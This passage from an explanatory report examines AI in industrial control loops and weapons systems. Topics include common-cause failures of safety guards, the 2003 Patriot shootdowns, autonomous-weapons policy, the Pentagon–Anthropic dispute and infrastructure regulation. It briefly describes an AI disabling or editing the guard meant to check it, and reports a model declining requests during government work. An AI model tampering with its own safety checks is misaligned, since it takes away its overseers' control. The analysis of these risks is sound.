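Suppose an AI sends a dangerous command once every 280 hours, the worst rate consistent with the 840-hour run, and the guard misses one such command in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command gets through once every 280,000 hours, or about 32 years. Now suppose that 5% of the AI's dangerous commands come from a fault that also disables the guard, such as a bad sensor that both rely on. A dangerous command then gets through about every 5,600 hours, or every eight months. Lowering the guard's miss rate would make almost no difference, because the shared fault now causes nearly all the failures.

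The stuck level sensor above is a fault of this kind. A float switch like the one on the town's tank would protect against it because the switch doesn't use the level sensor.

Software and networks can create the same dependence. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex protects a plant only if the safety controller and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle. An AI on the same computer could use up the computer's memory or crash it. *S3A* describes moving the safety controller and decision module onto a chip separate from the processor that runs the complex controller. On a shared network, a flood of traffic could also stop the filter's commands from reaching the valve.

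The guard also offers no protection if the AI, or an intruder using its login, can edit it. Jamshidi and colleagues' guarantees for their system depend on nobody tampering with the code that makes the final choice or with its list of approved actions. In 2017 intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the workstation used to program its safety system and tried to alter the safety controllers. The attempt tripped the controllers' internal checks, and the controllers shut the process down. Staff had left the controllers' key switches in the position that allows programming. A hand-turned switch protects the guard better than a password does, because neither an AI nor a remote intruder can turn it.

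Shared assumptions are harder to find. Butler and Finelli doubted that separately written programs fail independently, and Daniels and Tudor describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that supports this doubt. Different people wrote programs to the same specification, and more than one program failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Les Hatton later calculated from the same data that a majority vote among three versions would still be five to nine times as reliable as a single version. A second AI that checks the first may therefore help, but multiplying their failure rates would not reliably estimate how often both fail. The same applies if a company uses one AI assistant to write both the control program and the limits that guard it, since a misreading of the plant's documents could end up in both.

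## What is different about defence systems?

Safety filters, fallback controllers and long test runs work best when a process keeps behaving much as it did during testing. In war, an opponent studies the system and changes tactics to mislead it. An army therefore has to assume that someone is looking for conditions missing from the training data, which a water company would meet only by bad luck. The military analyst Paul Scharre gives a small example in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. US Marines spent several days walking around in front of a detection system so that engineers could train it to recognise people. Eight of them then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight.

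Mistakes also do more harm, because a wrong shot can kill an ally or widen a war. But keeping automation out can be dangerous too. A waterworks that goes back to PID control gives up some energy savings, but a missile may hit a ship while its crew is still deciding whether to approve a shot.

### How Patriot fires by itself

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks an object, and software classifies it by its flight path and other characteristics. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system over 35 years, describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, which corresponds to approval in a plant. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which corresponds to supervision. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

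Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where mistaken identity is much more likely. The Army therefore told its first Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, it used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, because people can't manage each step of such an interception fast enough.

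Iraq's Al Samoud missile took only three to four minutes to arrive, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). Operators have even less time for each missile when many arrive together. If 30 missiles arrive over two minutes and an operator needs 20 seconds to assess each one, the operator can assess only six.

The same slides compare the cost of the two possible errors. Failing to launch could cost thousands of lives, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would cost fewer than ten. If $p$ is the probability that a track is a real missile, firing costs fewer lives on average when

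$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}},$$

where $C_{\text{false}}$ is the number killed by a wrong shot and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the number killed by a missile that gets through. With 10 and 1,000 deaths, the crew should fire if there is more than about a 1% chance that the track is a missile. This helps to explain why crews lean towards firing. But if the missile threatens only the 20 people at the battery, and the aircraft has a crew of two, the threshold rises to 9%. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting a few seconds for better information.

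### What the inquiries into the 2003 shootdowns found

On 22 March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing the jet's two crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the summary of the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a jet descending to land. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, and the jet might have survived.

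Normally the aircraft would have identified itself. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment on the ground sends a signal, and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado's unit had a fault, probably in its power supply, that did not show in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler IFF mode. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery could find out what else was flying only by radio, relayed through a neighbouring battery.

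The American account is narrower. The US military's investigation attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two accounts are compatible, but someone who read only the American one might conclude that repairing transponders would be enough.

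The second shootdown, of a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, happened after commanders had tried to put a person back in the loop. They kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could check a target before the system fired. According to Hawley, radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile, searching for the false target, hit the F-18 and killed the pilot. The added human step had created a new way to fail, because an order the officer meant as preparation now allowed the system to fire.

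An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In a 2007 report for the Army Research Laboratory, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, he traced the cause to earlier decisions. Operational tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks, but the training did not reflect this. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and they practised routines rather than judgement. The board itself concluded that the Army should not have entrusted such a deadly weapon to crews with so little training. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), operators had also concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills needed to track everything else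 in the sky.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot more favourably. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board rated eight of those engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. Over the same period, coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. US batteries shot down two aircraft, about one per 20,000 flights, but those two shootdowns were 18% of the batteries' 11 engagements. When threats are rare and friendly aircraft are many, even a low error rate can make a large share of engagements mistaken, just as a 99% accurate fault detector raises mostly false alarms when faults are rare. The board recommended more operator control but accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system.

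### Weapons that select their own targets

Patriot's operators defend a place against things flying towards it, while other weapons search for a target. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 with its last published revision in January 2023, sets US policy on both. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

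The directive does not require a human in the loop. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target before launch, and American diplomats have defended the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible. The directive also does not ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense. It requires testing, and senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding unless it is exempt. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming attacks, so a system like Patriot would probably not need that review.

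The policy is now changing. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. It had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The new text describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and states that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both can be accurate, because the doctrine describes a possible future,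 not present practice.

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons that works by consensus. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. On 21 November 2026 the parties agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord. They agreed to "develop" it because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", as Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. No treaty specific to autonomous weapons exists, and the agreement does not commit any country to a binding one.

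### Nuclear command

Agreement on human control is strongest for nuclear command. Presidents Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025, enacted that December, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. The Biden administration had also barred agencies from using AI to remove people from steps critical to informing or executing such a decision. Trump's June memorandum ordered a new governance policy for national security systems, and it isn't clear whether the Biden rule survives.

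The Lima statement was not a treaty and has no means of verification. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which depends on earlier steps. Satellites and radars detect a launch, software and analysts interpret the signals, advisers present options, the president decides, and officers transmit and execute the order. If AI misreads the satellite data, the president still decides, but on false information and with perhaps 10 minutes to act. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds. An officer trained as the Patriot crews were, to trust the system and react quickly, might have passed the warning on.

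A few strategists want more automation even here. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that faster missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated system to guarantee retaliation. Their argument depends on the enemy knowing about the system and believing it works. But the system would also have to be right every time for decades, and nobody can test it against a real attack. More warning sensors and better-protected communications would address the shortage of time without the risk of an automated error.

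### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute over who sets the limits on military AI reached the courts. In January the Pentagon had adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which was already supplying its Claude models for classified work, insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's models are not reliable enough to run weapons without people, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence. He considered mass surveillance of Americans incompatible with democratic values.

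The Pentagon feared that a supplier's restrictions could lead a model to refuse a request during an operation, and that people could die as a result. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon's evidence to the court included a case in which researchers at an agency put questions to Claude and it declined to answer, and a statement by Anthropic that a possible operation would breach its terms. Anthropic describes two exceptions, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described much broader restrictions. He told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms excluded battlefield management and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

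Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws on 3 March, which barred its products from defence contracts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send it updates. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

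MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former security officials asked the court to reconsider. They argued that the decision punishes companies for having safeguards and that the Pentagon announced it before doing the required review. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. The exclusion stands until the full court takes the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought it probably would.

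The Pentagon's concern about dependence is reasonable. A water company would also worry if its AI supplier could change which tasks the controller would perform. But CNBC reported that the military used Claude to support operations against Iran after the talks had collapsed, which makes the danger look less urgent. A customer that objects to a supplier's terms can also buy from someone else. The designation went further and barred contractors from using Claude in their defence work.

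### The case for more autonomy and the case for less

Hegseth's case for autonomy rests on speed and numbers. When he announced plans for an autonomous warfare command in September, he said that war was changing faster than the process supporting it, according to *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The report attributes about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine to drones. Jamming strengthens his case, because a drone that needs a person's approval is useless once it loses its radio link. His September memo on defences against drones tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This is sound advice if commanders estimate both risks.

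People also make fatal mistakes when firing is not automatic. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the ship's crew, under stress, believed it was descending to attack. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a machine does not need to protect itself, so it could hold fire until a target's identity was clearer. The Tornado's crew might have lived if the battery had done the same.

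Opponents answer that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. In AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out that a soldier who fires a bullet knows roughly where it will go, but one who launches an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit. Critics such as Scharre also worry that two automated forces could escalate a conflict by reacting to each other's errors before either government understood what had happened. Hawley considers it unreasonable to expect reliable human supervision of a complex automated system, and warns that an inadequately trained crew makes a system fully automatic in practice.

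The two camps disagree less about a ship's last-second defence against missiles than about weapons that target people. The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't predict, and limiting the rest by target, place and duration. This would still allow many defensive systems. The hardest cases are in between, such as a drone that loses contact with its operator above a town. Neither side can settle these cases with public evidence, because armed forces rarely publish how often such weapons select the wrong target.

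### Bases as infrastructure

Military bases also have ordinary control loops for power, water, cooling and door locks. An attacker who shuts down a command centre's cooling may stop its computers without attacking any weapons. Most American bases buy their electricity from the civilian grid, and the Defense Science Board warned in 2008 that this left critical missions exposed to long blackouts. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the armed services were struggling even to list the industrial control systems on their installations.

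An opponent can therefore reach a base through its suppliers. In 2023 Microsoft reported that a Chinese state hacking group it called Volt Typhoon had broken into infrastructure organisations in Guam, a Pacific island with major US bases. American agencies concluded in 2024 that the group was preparing to disrupt control equipment in a crisis.

Personal devices can reveal a military base without being hacked. In November 2017 the fitness company Strava published a map of about a billion activities that its users had recorded. Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed in January 2018 that it showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan. The soldiers' routes stood out because hardly anyone else in the surrounding desert owned a tracker, whereas in a city they would have been hidden among thousands of others. In August 2018 the Pentagon banned the use of location features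 on phones, watches and trackers in operational areas.

AI building controls could cause a similar leak. A controller that saves energy by learning when rooms are occupied also records when a unit leaves, and a cloud supplier would hold that record. Running the model on the base's own computers would keep most of the energy saving without sending the record outside.

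## What do laws and official guidance require?

The United States, the European Union, Britain and Canada have no general ban on AI in control loops, and the most detailed official advice is voluntary. Civilian plants have no equivalent of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which specifies the systems that senior officials must review. Binding rules exist for nuclear plants, large power grids and, from December 2027, some AI in European infrastructure. Most of these rules cover AI only because they cover any new equipment or software.

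### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and ASD (Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency), published the guidance that earlier sections draw on. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, and has four principles.

1. **Understand AI.** Operators should learn how AI fails and agree with suppliers who is responsible for what. Staff should keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI's output.
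2. **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** Operators should ask whether they need AI at all, protect plant data, question vendors and look for problems such as delay.
3. **Establish governance and assurance.** Operators should name the people accountable for the AI, include it in their security audits, and test it away from the live plant.
4. **Embed oversight and failsafes.** Operators should list every AI component, log its inputs and outputs, and plan how to bypass it.

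Under the second principle, the agencies advise operators to consider whether an established tool would meet their needs before they try a more complex one. In the Oak Ridge tests, standard rules achieved most of the AI's saving, which supports this advice. The guidance gives the hypothetical example of an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying it, the operator sets targets, including a 25% cut in downtime and a 15% cut in maintenance costs, which makes a disappointing product easier to reject. The American signals intelligence agency, one of the partners, is firmer in its summary, advising operators to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

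CISA and its partners advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, but do not tell them to avoid it. They also give advice for AI that updates control logic, and recommend safety thresholds and points where a person can intervene. Their strongest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology (OT). It isn't clear whether they would say the same of a small trained network that only closes a valve.

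Both of the guidance's worked examples concern predictive maintenance, so it gives much less detail on using AI to change setpoints. Michael Hoffman gives more specific advice in the SANS survey, as reported by Help Net Security. He recommends putting software between the AI and the controller to reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast values can change, and flag anything outside the normal range.

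The agencies also want operators to use their contracts to make vendors disclose where their products contain AI, warn customers if they find that the AI can give bad advice, and let operators switch AI features off. These terms matter because ordinary equipment that a plant would have bought anyway can contain AI. But customers may have little leverage. In another SANS survey, reported by Help Net Security, 58% of respondents said they would be out of operation within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared, and only 10% said they could carry on indefinitely.

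BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks and Palo Alto Networks contributed to the guidance, as did some unnamed Australian infrastructure organisations. BP is the only named company that mainly runs plants, while the other five sell network or security products. The agencies state that following the guidance is voluntary.

### Zero trust for plants

A zero-trust network checks every request for access, even from users and devices already inside it. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, published on 29 April 2026 with four other US government bodies, explains why plants can't use the office version unchanged. An ordinary security scan can knock an old controller offline, and a strict login system could lock out an operator in an emergency. The guide therefore calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests special accounts that expire quickly and leave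 a record of their use.

Much of this applies to AI. CISA recommends setting read and write permissions for individual values in a PLC, so the water company could let an AI read every sensor but write only one tank's setpoint. It also recommends separating control systems from safety systems. Changes should pass engineering, safety, operational and maintenance reviews, with a full backup immediately before and after. Each new version of an AI model would have to go through the same process. This is slow, but it would have caught some of the configuration mistakes described earlier.

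CISA wrote the guide mainly for federal agencies, but other operators may choose to use it. In October, NSA issued similar advice for military and national security networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. ExecutiveGov also reports that an executive order of 29 September told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, so searches for newer American guidance may need both terms.

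### Which infrastructure AI the EU regulates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for AI it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include AI meant to serve as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Article 3 of the 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a narrower description: systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Its examples are systems for monitoring water pressure and for controlling fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

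Suppose the water company is in the EU and buys two AI systems. The first monitors pressure in the mains and raises an alarm when it falls. It controls no equipment, but it closely matches the recital's example and is probably high-risk. The second changes the tank's setpoints to save electricity. It has no safety function and the company needs something to control the tank, so under the recital it is probably not a safety component. Under Article 3 it could be one, because a bad schedule might leave firefighters without water. A recital helps to interpret an article but can't override it, so a cautious supplier would treat both systems as high-risk. A supplier that wanted to avoid the duties could argue that the second system is not high-risk, even though it controls the water.

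Under the EU AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. For infrastructure systems listed in Annex III, the supplier assesses its own compliance and doesn't need approval from an outside body. The operator must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the supplier must report it within two days of finding out. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

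Article 14 requires a design that lets people override or stop the system and helps them stay aware of automation bias. It does not require a person to approve each command, so supervision can be enough. This is probably a better rule for a pump schedule than compulsory approval, because people are poor at checking frequent decisions. It does depend on the operator providing enough trained staff.

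These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for infrastructure, because it is on the Annex III list, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product-safety law, such as the safety components of lifts. Systems in service before their date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It isn't clear whether a controller that retrains every day, as the one at the Trane sites did, would stay exempt.

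The EU's Machinery Regulation is stricter about learned safety functions. From 20 January 2027, it requires an outside body to assess machine-learning safety components whose behaviour can evolve. It covers machines such as industrial robots, so it would not apply to a waterworks as a whole.

### Nuclear regulators

A nuclear operator must satisfy its regulator that a plant is safe, whether or not a change involves AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an AI strategy in 2023 with a scale much like the four levels of authority, running from AI that gives people information to AI that makes decisions without them. In September 2024 the NRC, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They suggest judging each use by how much autonomy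 the AI has and what would happen if it failed. The paper sets out principles and creates no new requirements.

Older American rules may matter more. One requires reactors to keep protection systems separate from control systems. Another allows only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls. This rule does not prohibit automation, since many plants already use automatic equipment to move control rods, but it is uncertain how the NRC would apply it to a learned controller. A plant can also make some changes without the NRC's prior approval if they pass a set of tests, one of which is that they add no more than a minimal risk of failure in equipment important to safety. An AI that optimised a minor cooling system might qualify. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations by November 2026, so operators should check the current wording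 of these rules.

Britain sets goals instead of detailed rules. A licence holder has to show that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. This leaves room for AI, but the regulator can reject a weak argument. A licence holder using a learned controller would face the problem of showing a low failure rate from limited testing.

None of the three regulators bans AI from control functions, but none is known to have approved a learned controller for a power reactor's controls or safety systems. The uses companies have publicised give AI much less authority. For example, staff at the Diablo Canyon plant in California have used an AI tool to search technical documents.

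### Power grids, water and chemicals

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for the bulk power system, which mostly means larger power plants and lines of 100 kilovolts or more. These standards are enforceable in the United States and much of Canada. NERC's cybersecurity standards cover access to control computers, software changes, remote connections and suppliers. They concentrate on equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. An AI that changes a large generator's output could meet that test, but one that predicts next month's repairs usually would not.

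Another NERC standard requires certified operators at the desks that run the grid in real time, but it does not limit how much of their work software may do. Computers have adjusted generators every few seconds for decades. NERC audits utilities and does not approve products, so a utility would not need its approval before using a learned controller. NERC's standards for the bulk power system also exclude most local distribution lines, where the learned voltage control tested in several published experiments would be used.

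American water utilities have lighter duties. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, and to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency every five years that they have done so. The law sets no minimum security measures. In 2023 the agency told states to check cybersecurity during inspections, but withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations challenged it in court.

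US workplace safety rules set a stronger requirement for chemical plants that handle enough hazardous material. Before changing a process's technology or equipment, the company must document the technical reasons and the effect on safety. Replacing a PID loop with a learned controller would almost certainly count as such a change. A 2025 Montana law explicitly covers AI. It requires anyone who deploys a critical AI system that controls infrastructure to write a risk management policy, though only after deployment.

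| Rule | Binding? | Levels of authority covered | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, 2025 | No | All four, with advice to limit control without a person in the loop | Nobody |
| Zero-trust guide, 2026 | No | Any, through access permissions | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for infrastructure from December 2027 | Any, if the AI is a safety component | The supplier documents its own compliance, and the operator oversees the AI and keeps logs |
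| Nuclear rules in the US, Britain and Canada | Yes | Any that affects plant safety | The licence holder justifies the change |
| NERC standards | Yes, for the bulk grid | Mainly AI that could harm the grid within 15 minutes | The utility shows auditors its controls on access and changes, and its certified operators |
| US water law, 2018 | Yes, above 3,300 people served | None specifically | The utility certifies that it has assessed its risks |
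| US chemical safety rules | Yes, above set quantities | Any that changes the process | The company documents the effect on safety beforehand |

### What no rule covers

None of these rules makes operators tell the public how much authority their AI has. The EU will list high-risk infrastructure systems in national registers instead of its main public database. According to Help Net Security, 37% of organisations in the SANS survey had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, optimisation or process control. Without a register, nobody outside those organisations can tell which systems change setpoints and which only advise.

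The rules also apply to each operator or product separately, so a regulator could find each of 50 waterworks acceptable without noticing that all 50 used the same model. No rule in the table limits how many sites may depend on one model or requires a supplier to install updates at a few sites first.

The law also rarely requires operators to test their fallback. Nuclear operators must train on simulators, and grid operators must prepare for blackouts. An American water utility must write an emergency plan, but the 2018 law does not require it to prove that its staff can run the pumps with the AI switched off.

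### The proposals of late 2026

In October the OT Cybersecurity Coalition asked CISA to issue a binding directive on OT in federal civilian agencies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*. The coalition is an industry group whose founders include Nozomi Networks and Forescout. The directive would set a baseline for listing equipment, dividing networks, controlling remote access and testing recovery. There is a good case for it, because an agency cannot know which of its equipment contains AI if it does not know what equipment it has. Shortly before the request, government auditors found that only seven of 22 agencies had fully met a requirement to list their networked equipment, two years after the deadline.

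John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo objected that the proposal leaves out software fixes. The directive would not bind private or local operators, but the Coalition expects it to show them what the government considers good practice.

On 17 November the group published a broader report, OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, with 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. The recommendations draw on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and aim to strengthen basic security, help plants use AI for cyber defence, and improve resilience during disruption. According to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), the report also calls for protecting old equipment that can't be updated and giving more money to poorer operators. The money may matter most to small water companies,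 which could already follow much of CISA's free advice if they had the staff.

John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that the recommendations were all good advice but that operators needed them 15 or 20 years ago. He argued that such reports underestimate how hard it is to replace or isolate equipment that supplies power or water around the clock. His criticism applies less to new AI, because operators can refuse a new connection far more easily than they can remove an old one.

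The recommendation on cyber defence would bring more AI into plants. A defensive AI that blocks suspicious traffic may never change a setpoint, but it could cut the link between a PLC and its operators if it misclassified an unusual command as an attack. Like a learned controller, it would therefore need limited authority and a fallback.

Two Republican US House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, made a different proposal in November. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they want to remove Chinese-developed models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. The proposal is not law. It would restrict models based on where they were developed, regardless of their level of authority. Chinese open-weight models are cheap and can run inside a plant, so a ban could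 push a utility towards an American cloud service that needs an outside connection. The chairmen also warn that models may contain functions that ordinary security tests miss. Running a model locally would not remove that risk, though a read-only connection would limit what such a function could do.

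## How strong is the case for keeping AI out of control loops?

The rules leave most operators free to decide whether AI should control equipment. Some engineers and security specialists think operators should not let it do so where a failure would be catastrophic. Their argument has five premises.

1. The worst losses are very large and fall on the public, while the company keeps the savings. This is true whatever controls the plant.
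2. Nobody can show that a learned controller is reliable enough for such work, since even four years of clean running is too little evidence for the lowest safety integrity level. This applies to learned systems, connected or not.
3. Every connection gives intruders another way in. This applies to networked systems, learned or not.
4. Complexity makes a failure harder to diagnose and recover from. This applies to both, because networks hide what depends on what and learned controllers hide the reasons for their commands.
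5. Manual skill is slow to rebuild once staff have lost it. This also applies to both, and to ordinary automation.

The case for keeping learned or networked systems out of any function whose failure would be catastrophic also has to assume that the alternative is safer and that nothing would stop a bad command before it did harm. Most of the good objections are to one of these two assumptions.

### Who holds which version

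*A Rubicon* (2018), by the American computer security specialist Daniel Geer, makes the fullest case for keeping AI out of control loops. Geer argues that risk comes from dependence, and that complex software hides how much one system depends on another. As failures become rarer, he says, people assume they are safe and depend on the software even more. He would trust a machine-learning algorithm only if people could find out, on demand, why it made a decision.

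Geer also explains why a backup has to work by a different mechanism from the original. A second copy of the same equipment protects against random faults, but an attacker can break both copies in the same way. He would keep the computers but wants an "accessible, continuously exercised analog option" alongside them, and argues that keeping one is cheap because society has already paid for the old equipment. He goes too far when he suggests that manual methods almost never fail together, since a storm that blocks the roads stops every repair crew at once.

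Andy Bochman, a grid strategist at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, objects to digital connections in general, whether or not they involve AI. According to Today's General Counsel's *Cybersecurity Is a Myth, Says Expert* (2018), his method is for a company to identify the functions whose failure would threaten its survival, isolate them from the internet as far as possible, minimise their use of digital technology, and back them up with analogue devices and trusted people. His Harvard Business Review article, quoted in NettedAutomation's *Great Article on Internet Insecurity* (2018), calls this "a smart engineering step forward" that may look like a step backward.

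In IoT World Today's *Giving Low-Tech, Industrial-Grade Cyber Defense Its Due*, an interviewer asked Bochman about hardwired vibration sensors and Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while operators saw normal readings. Bochman replied that this was the crux of his article. Malware can't alter the reading of a sensor wired straight to a gauge. The laboratory now teaches a milder version of his approach. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) describes its aim as finding the most essential functions and then "selectively" reducing or removing the digital pathways that attackers could use.

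Congress took up the idea after an attack on Ukraine's grid in 2015. Route Fifty's *Plan to Dumb-Down the Power Grid In Name of Cybersecurity Passes Senate* (2018) describes a bill to test analogue, non-digital and physical systems on the American grid, which its sponsors called a "retro" approach. The bill became law in December 2019 as part of a defence act and set up a two-year pilot programme (Office of Senator Jim Risch, *Risch, King Bill Protecting Energy Grid from Cyberattacks Becomes Law*, 2019). The version approved by the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources (*Securing Energy Infrastructure Act*, 2019) made participation voluntary, authorised $11.5 million and gave agencies no new power to regulate. The United States therefore chose to study analogue backups rather than require them, and it isn't clear how many utilities have installed any as a result.

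In July 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), CISA (2026) and other partners advised operators to build points where they can physically cut vital equipment off from every other network, and to plan to run that way for an extended period. They didn't ask operators to stay disconnected, and they acknowledged that isolation forces staff to do some work by hand and isn't feasible everywhere. Isolated systems also miss software fixes. A plant that can't run without a cloud-based AI service couldn't follow this advice.

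### What Ukraine's recovery shows

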